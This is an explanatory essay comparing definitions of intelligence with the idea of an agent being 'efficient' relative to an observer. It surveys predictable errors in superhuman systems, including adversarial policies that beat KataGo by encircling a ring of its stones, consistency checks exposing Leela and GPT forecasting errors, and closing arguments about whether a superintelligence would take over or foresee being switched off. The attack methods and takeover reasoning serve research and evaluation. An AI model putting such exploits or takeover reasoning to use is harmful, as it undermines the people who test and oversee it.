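Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is the one closest to instrumental efficiency, since both concern success at goals and neither requires the agent to think like a person. But an agent can be efficient in a single narrow domain, while Legg and Hutter require breadth. Their definition also gives credit for partial success, so an agent that usually reaches its goals does well even if you could easily have shown it how to reach the rest.

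The AI researcher Pei Wang emphasized adaptation instead. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes his definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By that standard the sheet of paper has no intelligence, because it already contains all the knowledge it needs and never adapts.

### Learning a lot from a little

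Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" any amount of it by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. Here "efficiency" has its everyday meaning of getting a lot out of a little, which Yudkowsky's term doesn't. Roughly, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

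to a system's score, and the score is an average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks you value more.

Chollet defines these terms relative to the shortest program that would do the task well enough. *Priors* are the fraction of that program's information that the system starts with. *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives in training, measured on the same scale. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction still missing given the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. If nothing is missing, the task requires no generalisation and contributes nothing to the score.

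Suppose two learners start with 20% of the information and end up equally skilled. The fast learner absorbs the other 80% the first time she sees it, so her priors and experience add up to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The slow learner has to see that 80% twice. The repeats count as experience because the information is still new to him, so his total is 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8. If the generalisation difficulty is the same, her score is 1.8 times his.

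Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all agents on one absolute scale. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest known methods at finding the *longest* route. He concludes that researchers should measure intelligence over tasks that matter to people. Yudkowsky also uses people as the reference, but as the ones trying to improve on the agent, not as the basis for choosing tasks.

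The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that acquiring skills is all people mean by the word. Chollet allows that many definitions may be valid and says that his is meant to be useful for research.

### Matching a well-educated adult

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from *Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory*, the leading account of human mental abilities. That theory places general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper tests ten broad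 abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because an AI could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore compares different ways of combining the ten scores. If you multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, GPT-5's total falls to 0, because one of its scores is zero.

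*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this definition with stating precisely whom the AI has to match, but finds that it leaves open whether an AI qualifies if it performs only when someone prompts it.

Matching an educated adult is a much lower standard than efficiency relative to humanity. Educated adults make many errors that other people can predict, so an AI could score 100% on the first standard and still make the same errors. The score also gives no extra credit for exceeding human ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes another framework, "Levels of AGI", which separates how well a system performs from how many tasks it can do. Efficiency makes a similar separation, since you can demand more breadth by widening the domain and more depth by choosing a stronger observer.

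### Four cases

The following cases show where these ideas disagree. The observer is you, and you play a little chess.

- The first is the sheet of perfect tic-tac-toe replies.
- The second is Deep Blue, which can only play chess.
- The third is a girl who learns very quickly but has never been to school. She learned the rules of chess this morning.
- The fourth is a brilliant physicist who always underestimates how long her projects will take. When she says 10 weeks, you know to expect about 13.

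| | g factor | Goals in many environments | Skill-acquisition efficiency | Match for an educated adult | Efficient relative to you? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet of replies | Doesn't apply | Very low | Zero | About 0% | Yes, at tic-tac-toe |
| Deep Blue | Doesn't apply | Very low | About zero | About 0% | Yes, at chess |
| Fast learner | High, but low on tests of knowledge | High | High | Well below 100% | Not yet, at chess |
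| Biased physicist | High | High | Probably high | Close to 100% | Yes in physics, no on deadlines |

The girl is far better than Deep Blue at achieving goals in many environments and at acquiring skills, but you can improve on her chess moves and not on Deep Blue's. Efficiency depends on how well she plays now, while the other two measures largely reflect how well she would handle something new. In a year, you may not be able to improve on her moves either. She would then count as efficient relative to you at chess, though she might be no more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

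Programs can become efficient without learning quickly. According to *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, AlphaGo needed a hundred million games of training to reach the level of a top Go professional, more than any person could play in a lifetime. All that experience counts against the program in Chollet's formula, but it doesn't affect whether you can find a better move than the program's.

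The girl also does poorly by the standard of an educated adult. Knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing make up 30% of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, and she would lose most of that. Psychologists distinguish *fluid* intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised* intelligence, what a person has already learned. Chollet wants tests of AI to leave out crystallised abilities, since a system that learns efficiently will acquire them anyway. *A Definition of AGI* includes them because it measures what a system can already do.

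The physicist's bias barely affects the first four columns, because each combines results from many tasks. Efficiency doesn't average over tasks, so a single predictable error is enough to make her inefficient about deadlines. This doesn't rank her below the sheet of paper, because the two verdicts concern different domains. If she started multiplying her own estimates by 1.3, you could no longer correct them, and she would be efficient relative to you. She is already efficient relative to a new colleague who doesn't know about her bias, because he can't correct her estimates even now. Efficiency is the only one of the five columns that depends on who is judging her.

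### How the agent produces its results

Efficiency doesn't depend on how an agent reaches its answers. A tic-tac-toe player could look up its moves on a sheet, search every line of play to the end, or reason from general principles, and its efficiency would be the same as long as it made the same moves.

Legg and Hutter's score also depends only on what the agent does. An impossibly large table that copied a very intelligent agent's action after every possible history would have the same policy as that agent, and therefore the same score. This is hard to reconcile with a remark in *Universal Intelligence* that intelligence is not the ability to deal with a fully known environment. The table does no learning, and it succeeds because someone filled in the right answers beforehand.

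Other ordinary ideas of intelligence depend on where the answers come from. Psychologists assume that people haven't practised for an intelligence test. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote a program, ANALOGY, that could solve a kind of geometric puzzle found in such tests. On Chollet's view, the programmer solved the puzzles and the program recorded his solution. The same reasoning explains why people admire a chess champion more than a chess program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a human champion must have used general abilities that she could have applied to many other things, whereas a program can play well without them.

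Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish an ability from a workaround. A language model that can't store new memories can sometimes compensate by rereading a huge amount of text each time it answers. They give this no credit as long-term memory, partly because rereading takes a lot of computation and fails for work that builds up over weeks. Under the efficiency criterion, the workaround would get full credit wherever it succeeded, and would count against the model only where it failed in a way you could improve on.

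### How far ahead the agent is

If you can't improve on either of two chess programs, you can't use efficiency to determine which is stronger, let alone by how much. You could get a rough idea by checking whether stronger observers can improve on them, starting with a club player, then a grandmaster, then a grandmaster with a computer. But you would learn only which observers can improve on each program, not how large the gaps are. The method also stops working once no available observer can find an improvement.

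The numerical measures also have limits. An IQ of 130 means a person scored higher than about 98% of people, not that she is 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. The AGI score stops at 100%, so it can't distinguish a well-educated adult from a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which Hendrycks and colleagues define separately. The formulas of Chollet and of Legg and Hutter have no ceiling at human level, but both rely on the length of the shortest possible program, which no general method can calculate.

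### Should competence and intelligence be kept apart?

The post *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* argues that Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence describes competence instead. If a person loses her legs, she can achieve fewer goals in many environments, but she hasn't become less intelligent. A company can achieve more than any one employee partly because it has more hands and eyes. The post recommends studying sensors, limbs, memory and processing speed separately from intelligence, so that one can ask what would happen if only one of them changed.

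The post divides thinking into levels. At the lowest level, an agent looks up a stored response. At the next, it uses a model of the world to work out what to do. The post reserves "intelligence" for a third level, the process that builds and improves those models. An agent with good models may never need that process in a familiar environment, in which case its behaviour won't show how intelligent it is.

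A commenter objects that people use "intelligence" for much more than this. The commenter's example is a hunter-gatherer who can't climb a thorny tree and works out that he can knock down the fruit with a branch, which is the kind of problem-solving people most often mean by intelligence. The author replies that the man may have solved this with models he already had, which would put it at the second level. If so, the proposed definition excludes one of the clearest everyday examples of intelligence. That is a good reason to give the third level another name, but not to ignore the distinction.

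Efficiency differs from both competence and intelligence. Instrumental efficiency compares an agent's choice only with the options open to it, so someone who has lost her legs can be as efficient as before, even though she is less competent. The sheet of tic-tac-toe replies is efficient at the lowest level, but it isn't intelligent in the post's sense.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, avoid the word "intelligence". They cite research showing that people associate it with being careful, socially competent and not dishonest. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with whatever links IQ to crime in people. They replace "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer",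 meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, such as making paperclips, in many environments. It need not be honest or conscious, or understand anything the way people do.

This is a good reply if you want to predict what an agent will achieve in domains where you already know how well it performs, but it is less helpful when the domain changes. Suppose two players never make a mistake at tic-tac-toe, one by looking up each move on a sheet and the other by reasoning from the rules. Their results are the same, but on a four-by-four board the sheet has no entries for the new positions, while the player who reasons can still work out a move. To predict that difference, you need to know how each player chooses its moves.

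## Do systems that outperform people still make errors that people can predict?

Yes, researchers have found such errors in programs that beat every human at chess and Go, although only experts or other programs can predict some of them. A program's record of wins covers only the positions that its usual opponents reach, so errors in other positions can go unnoticed for years.

### Chess engines and fortresses

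Strong players could once correct chess programs easily. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet by 4.5 games to 1.5 (Regan 2017, *Chess and Informatics*). By the time Yudkowsky wrote about efficiency, programs were far stronger than any human. Arbital treats them as efficient relative to ordinary players but not to the best ones, because some moves that look like mistakes are mistakes.

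The best-known weakness of chess programs (*engines*) is the *fortress*, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes a set of blocked positions for testing engines. In one of them, each side has a king and seven pawns, with all the pawns locked in place, and Black also has five rooks and a bishop. The bishop is stuck on the back rank behind Black's own pawns and blocks the rooks from reaching the open side of the board. The game is a draw, and a beginner who tries to find a way through for the rooks can see why. An engine can misjudge such a position because Black still has far more material however many moves the engine searches.

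*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an engine that evaluates positions with a neural network, was losing to Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. Leela drew by building a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break through. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its advantage at +7, which would normally mean an easy win, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. A larger network of the same type as Leela's put the chance of a draw at 76% and assigned 93% probability to the only move that held the draw.

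Another program could therefore predict that Stockfish's evaluation would be too high. The error probably affected its moves too, since an engine that evaluates fortresses as winning positions won't select moves to prevent them. The paper describes the network's judgement as closer to a human's than a conventional engine's is. That suggests strong players would also recognise the fortress, but the comparison was only between two programs.

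Some of a chess engine's errors can be detected only by a later version of it. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 in a match. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that Stockfish 14 identifies one of Stockfish 8's moves in the match as a crucial mistake. Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 11 both evaluated the position as slightly better for Black and found no danger. Stockfish 12 was the first version to evaluate positions with a neural network. The human commentator Daniel King also identified two positions in the match that Stockfish 8 had misjudged, but he did so after AlphaZero had shown how to exploit them, and explaining a mistake afterwards is much easier than predicting it.

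### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

Although nobody can look up the correct evaluation of a complicated chess position, a person can show that an engine is wrong if it gives different evaluations to two positions that must have the same value. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalized this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then test whether the system's answers are related in that way.

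Suppose you swap the colours on a chessboard and turn it around, so that White has Black's old position and Black has White's. Let $X$ be the value of the position to the player whose turn it is, which the swap doesn't change, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the engine's evaluations before and after. Once you have seen both, your own estimate is the single number

$$E[X \mid a, a', I],$$

where $I$ is everything else you know. This number can't equal both $a$ and $a'$ if they differ. You must therefore expect at least one of them to be too high or too low, so the engine isn't epistemically efficient relative to you. If the evaluations are 0.6 and 0 and you settle on 0.3, you are predicting that the first is 0.3 too high and the second 0.3 too low.

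Fluri and colleagues applied four such checks to Leela, using a setting at which it plays better than any human. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The checks compared its evaluations before and after swapping the colours, rotating or reflecting a board without pawns (where direction makes no difference), playing a *forced* move (the only legal one), and playing the move Leela recommended. The positions without pawns were random, and the others came from a database of games.

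| Check | Positions | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large errors are rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate dropped to 0% because White could now force checkmate. Leela was wrong about both the move and Black's chances. Stockfish also failed each type of check in some positions.

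Giving Leela enough computation to examine eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately with a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps the boards with the largest inconsistencies and varies them to look for worse ones. This found up to nine times as many of the serious failures as testing random boards did.

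These results show that the engine is inefficient relative to anyone who knows the rules of chess and can run it on two positions. They don't show that a beginner watching the engine play could correct its moves, because she wouldn't see the second evaluation. Even if she did, she would know only that at least one of the two was wrong, not which one.

The method works outside games, wherever right answers are unavailable or disputed. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after changing the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact that mattered most to the model's prediction, half of its "no violation"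 answers changed to "violation", but only 7% changed the other way. Someone who knew this but no human rights law could predict which way rewording a case would push the answer.

Passing the checks proves much less than failing them, because an engine that evaluated every chess position as a draw would pass all four despite being useless.

### A strategy that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

Go provides the clearest evidence that a superhuman program can make predictable errors. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human in ordinary games.

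Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the *attacker*, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's neural network to predict its replies. It had no other advantage and, like any player, could only place stones or pass.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves directly from its network's output, without searching ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

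The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a deeper weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. That estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture, too late to save the ring.

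This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 *visits* a move, a measure of how much the program searches and a level well beyond the best human players. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. But it plays ordinary Go badly. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the team's page *Human games*. (The three players therefore form a cycle, which an Elo rating can't represent.)

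A person can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on a popular Go server. He won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Against another program, Leela Zero, he won 6 of 9 games. A 5-kyu amateur, roughly an average club player, reportedly used the strategy successfully against KataGo too.

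### Whose errors could predict what?

Once Pelrine had studied the attack, KataGo was clearly inefficient relative to him. When it estimated its chance of winning at 99% with a ring on the board, he could predict that the figure was far too high. He could also name a better move, capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring came under threat.

Whether ordinary amateurs can predict these errors depends on what they have been told. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a program as *human-robust* if nobody of ordinary skill could take over a few of its decisions and reliably get a much better result. An all-knowing referee chooses which decisions the person takes over, but the person gets no hindsight. KataGo fails even the weakest version of this test, because an amateur would find the right defence against the paper's adversarial attacks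 almost every time.

But when the referee asks the amateur to step in at move 200, she learns that KataGo is about to go wrong. KataGo is inefficient relative to her only if she can work that out for herself. If she overruled it whenever she preferred another move, she would lose far more than she gained. Once somebody explains the danger of rings, though, she no longer needs the referee. So KataGo could stop being efficient relative to her from one day to the next, without either of them getting any better at ordinary Go.

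The weakness also shows why winning on average doesn't imply efficiency. Suppose dangerous rings arise by chance in one game in 10,000. Losing all of those games would lower KataGo's win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. But an opponent who knows how to produce a ring can do so in nearly every game. According to the team, Go players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and nobody was known to have exploited the flaw.

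### Trying to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers began training it against the attack in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, expected the network to remain exploitable for a while. It had learned to recognise the danger only a few moves before the capture, so an attacker could still win by making the loss unavoidable earlier. Successive networks would have to learn to recognise the danger earlier and earlier, until KataGo could do so in time to escape.

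The prediction was right. After Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the May 2023 network, the attacker won 47% of 400 games. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained a new attacker against each finished program.

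| Program | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder without stopping them. After the nine rounds, the hardened program reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program. The attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so more search was a good defence in this case. The hardened program also became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 version. A ranking by head-to-head results would therefore put the 2022 version higher, even though the hardened program was harder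 to exploit.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. To a person, the differences hardly matter, because the defence is always to capture the inner group in time. KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately, without picking up the general idea. One attacker instead got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, which amateurs would not do. The move depended on a recapture that would have broken the rules by repeating an earlier position.

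*Adversarial policies in Go*, another page from the team, reports that Pelrine learned one of the new strategies that worked against the December 2023 network and beat KataGo with it. After a year of training against this type of attack, KataGo was still inefficient relative to an expert.

### Beating KataGo with a head start

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls it the first official series victory by a human over KataGo under these conditions, which included a two-stone head start for Shin. Some analysts had thought a top human might need six stones. Shin had spent months studying the program, and he won the last game by playing quietly for territory.

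Shin's 2-1 win doesn't show that he could improve on KataGo's moves. He began the third game with a lead estimated at 18.5 points and won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about 7 points on him during play. He won the second game by 4.5, so if he began it with the same lead, KataGo gained about 14. These figures probably overstate the gap in skill, since a player who is far ahead will give up points to stay safe. He lost the first game from a winning position after one error in a corner, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Before the match, he had said that beating an AI in an even game was currently impossible.

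Shin said afterwards that KataGo's weakness is being "too perfect", since it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. If he is right, this is a predictable error in handicap games. A program that has learned by playing against itself is unlikely to learn to set traps that an equally strong player would see, even if a human might fall into them. But three games are far too few to test this, and Shin wasn't confident that he could keep beating KataGo with two stones.

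### Can a person and a system together beat the system alone?

An agent that is efficient relative to a person makes no errors that the person can correct. So if a person working with a system reliably does better than the system alone, the system was not efficient relative to that person. This test is useful because nobody has to explain what the system's errors were.

"Freestyle" chess tournaments, where entrants could use any computers they liked, tested a version of this question. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes one from 2005 in which people with ordinary computers did better than the strongest chess machines playing alone. The winners were two amateurs who used three computers at once. The engines of 2005 were therefore inefficient relative to these teams, which could find improvements on the engines' moves. The engines may not have been inefficient relative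 to the two amateurs alone, who might have found few of those improvements without comparing several engines. The result is also weak evidence about today's engines, which are much stronger.

Outside chess, teams of people and AI have done less well on average. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

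A system that outperforms people can still make errors that a person can predict, even if the person lowers its accuracy by overruling it. She may not yet have learned which of her disagreements to trust. Suppose a program reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 900 right. A doctor overrules it 60 times, fixing 20 errors and changing 40 correct answers to wrong ones, so together they get 880 right. But suppose the 20 errors she fixed were all on blurred images, and the 40 mistakes she introduced were all on sharp ones. If that pattern holds, she can predict some of the program's errors, and could get 920 right by overruling it only on blurred images.

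Therefore, if combining the doctor's opinion with the system's output improves the results, that is good evidence that the system is not efficient relative to her. Worse results are only weak evidence that it is efficient, because her own habits may have caused the loss. To show efficiency, one would have to show that no rule for using her opinion helped.

### Forecasts by language models

Forecasting is a good area in which to look for predictable errors, because the estimates are explicit and can eventually be compared with what happened. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts without needing to know the outcomes. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and its stronger successor GPT-4 about future events and checked whether each model's forecasts were consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to 1, and the predicted 100-metre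 world record shouldn't get slower in later years. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question changes nothing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

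If a model gives a 70% chance that an event will happen and a 50% chance that it won't, you know the two figures add up to 20 points too much. A trader who could sell the model bets on both sides at those prices would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whether or not the event happened. The trader wouldn't need to know anything about the event, so both models were inefficient relative to ordinary people who understood the rules of probability. Random variation in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

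When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Similarly, KataGo learned to avoid the attacks it had seen but remained vulnerable to new ones.

Later models became much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. In October 2025 the institute reported a mean squared error, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model. An efficient agent would be at least as accurate as its observers on average, so GPT-4.5 was not efficient relative to superforecasters as a group.

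The *AIA Forecaster* technical report (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and adjusts the result statistically, because language models tend to hedge by giving probabilities too close to 50%. Anyone who knows this can predict that an unadjusted forecast of 80% is probably too low and one of 20% too high, although the errors may cancel out overall. With this adjustment, the system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

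The system matched experts but still wasn't efficient. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, where people bet on future events, it was less accurate than the market price. But the average of its forecast and the market price was more accurate than the price alone. An observer with access to the system could therefore have reduced the market's errors, even though the system was the worse forecaster, just as your weaker estimate improved the agent's in the parcel example.

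### Do people know where a model will fail?

All these tests depend on somebody finding the errors, and people are not always good at predicting where a language model will make them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether they expected it to answer another correctly. The researchers collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks.

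People in this study generalised about language models as they would about another person. Someone who solves a hard physics problem can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, but the same inference is unsafe for a language model. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few impressive answers led people to trust them on too many other questions. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may fail on different questions.

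You also can't correct an error just by expecting it. You may know that a model often gets long multiplications wrong but not know whether its answer to a particular one is too high or too low. The model is then unreliable but epistemically efficient relative to you, unless you use a calculator.

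## What does the assumption of efficiency prove about superintelligence?

Nobody has observed an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity, so the claim that a superintelligence would be efficient is an assumption. People use this assumption to answer critics who predict that a superintelligence would make some particular mistake. They also treat efficiency as a requirement for superintelligence, and use it to argue that corporations aren't superintelligent.

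### Answering someone who predicts a mistake

In some films, a ruthless computer loses because it can't understand love or self-sacrifice. A reader commented on Arbital that an epistemically efficient agent would already have overcome this weakness. If the audience can foresee that the hero will give her life for her crew, an agent that is efficient relative to the audience expects it too, so the plot works only if the computer is worse than the audience at predicting people.

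This argument shows only that the computer won't lose in that particular way. Efficiency compares an agent's strategy with the agent's other options, all of which may be bad. A chess program that starts with only its king and pawns could play moves that no grandmaster can improve on and still lose to one.

For the same reason, efficiency doesn't imply power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also help an agent get what it wants, and that an AI might have little of any of them. She adds that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that elephants don't rule over gnats. Neither comparison is much evidence about a superintelligence, which would differ from people far more than people differ from one another. But an argument that a superintelligence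 would take control needs a premise beyond efficiency about what options it would have.

The reply also applies to predictions of disaster. Someone who says that an AI would take over the world is predicting a strategy, and you may be able to name a better one. Grace considers a player who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her. That player shouldn't spend her time gathering resources to invest in better chess. An efficient agent with a similarly short-term goal wouldn't take over the world either, if it had an easier way to succeed. A paperclip maximiser can always use more resources, but whether it would attempt a takeover still depends on how many resources that would use up and how likely it is to fail.

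The reply usually depends on a much weaker assumption than efficiency in all domains. By Arbital's own account, the reply assumes that a paperclip maximiser isn't stupid enough to miss something that seems obvious to a person after five minutes' thought. For the film, the reply only has to assume that the computer can predict one hero.

The assumption is much riskier when the mistake is hard to find. KataGo has let opponents capture a large ring of its stones when it could have prevented this by capturing the small group inside. Before 2022, someone might have used an argument of the same form as the paperclip argument to conclude that KataGo would never allow this, because it could prevent it.

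Appealing to the agent's efficiency answers someone who has forgotten how capable the agent is supposed to be, but not someone who has evidence of a particular weakness, such as a type of position the agent never encountered in training. That person is denying that the agent is efficient in that domain, so assuming that it is can't answer the objection.

Arbital recommends being at least as sceptical of a person who claims to outdo an efficient agent as an economist would be of an uncle who boasts of predicting General Motors' share price. The economist has good grounds for doubt because many traders have tried to beat the market and few have done so reliably, but there is no such record of attempts to outdo a superintelligence.

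### Does superintelligence imply efficiency?

If efficiency followed from superintelligence, there would be no need to assume it. The short proof in the Arbital comments, which did not cover the parcel example, is meant to show that efficiency does follow. The proof assumes that a superintelligence corrects every bias it knows about and predicts its own remaining errors better than people can.

But an agent can be better than people at predicting its errors on average and still miss one that they can see. Suppose a superintelligence forecasts the heights of 100 rivers, with a mean squared error of 100 square centimetres on each. A hydrologist adjusts every forecast. On 99 rivers, her adjustments raise the mean squared error to 150. On the last river, she has noticed that the forecasts are 8 cm too low on average, and correcting this cuts the mean squared error to 100 − 8² = 36. Her mean squared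 error across all the rivers is about 149. The superintelligence is therefore much better than she is at judging where its forecasts are wrong, but it isn't efficient relative to her on that one river.

You could repair the proof by requiring the superintelligence to be at least as good as people at predicting its error on *every* question, but the proof would then assume its conclusion. Once the superintelligence has made all the corrections it can, its best prediction of each remaining error is zero. The repaired premise therefore means that nobody can improve on a prediction of zero, which is the definition of epistemic efficiency.

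Efficiency relative to all of humanity is also an extremely demanding condition because it covers so many questions. Suppose there are a million possible errors that someone could predict. If the superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of making each one, independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need to cut the chance of each error to about one in 100 million. An agent that fell slightly short would still be extraordinarily capable, and people might never find its errors.

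The premise that a superintelligence corrects its known biases is more plausible. But it may know only that it makes some errors of a certain kind, and finding them may cost more than correcting them would save. Suppose an AI that schedules deliveries overestimates the time for one route by two minutes, which wastes $1 a year. If finding the error would take $50 of computing, the AI is better off leaving it alone, even though any driver on the route could correct it.

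Correcting one error can also cause others. Training KataGo against the ring attack made one version harder to exploit but worse at ordinary Go. And an agent may have a reason to *state* a biased estimate even when its private estimate is accurate. A used-car dealer may know exactly what a car is worth and still quote too much. A buyer can predict that the quote will be too high without finding a flaw in what the dealer believes.

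These exceptions matter least when an error would be very harmful to the agent, since it then has a strong reason to find and fix it. If a superintelligence would lose everything it wanted by failing to foresee that people could switch it off, it would have good reason to use a lot of computation on that question. It is therefore reasonable to expect efficiency in a very capable agent's most important decisions, but this doesn't make efficiency part of the definition of superintelligence.

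*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a definition that avoids this problem. It divides the work of intelligence into *prediction*, working out what you will observe before you observe it, and *steering*, finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A driver is predicting when she expects a traffic light to change, and steering when she picks a route to the airport. It describes a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem, at least where it is possible to do much better than people.

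Prediction and steering correspond to epistemic and instrumental efficiency, but the definition covers only performance, not whether people can find the machine's errors. "Almost every" allows exceptions, and "any human" compares the machine with one person at a time. A machine could therefore meet this definition and still have a weakness that a team of experts could predict.

### Do highly optimised agents look coherent?

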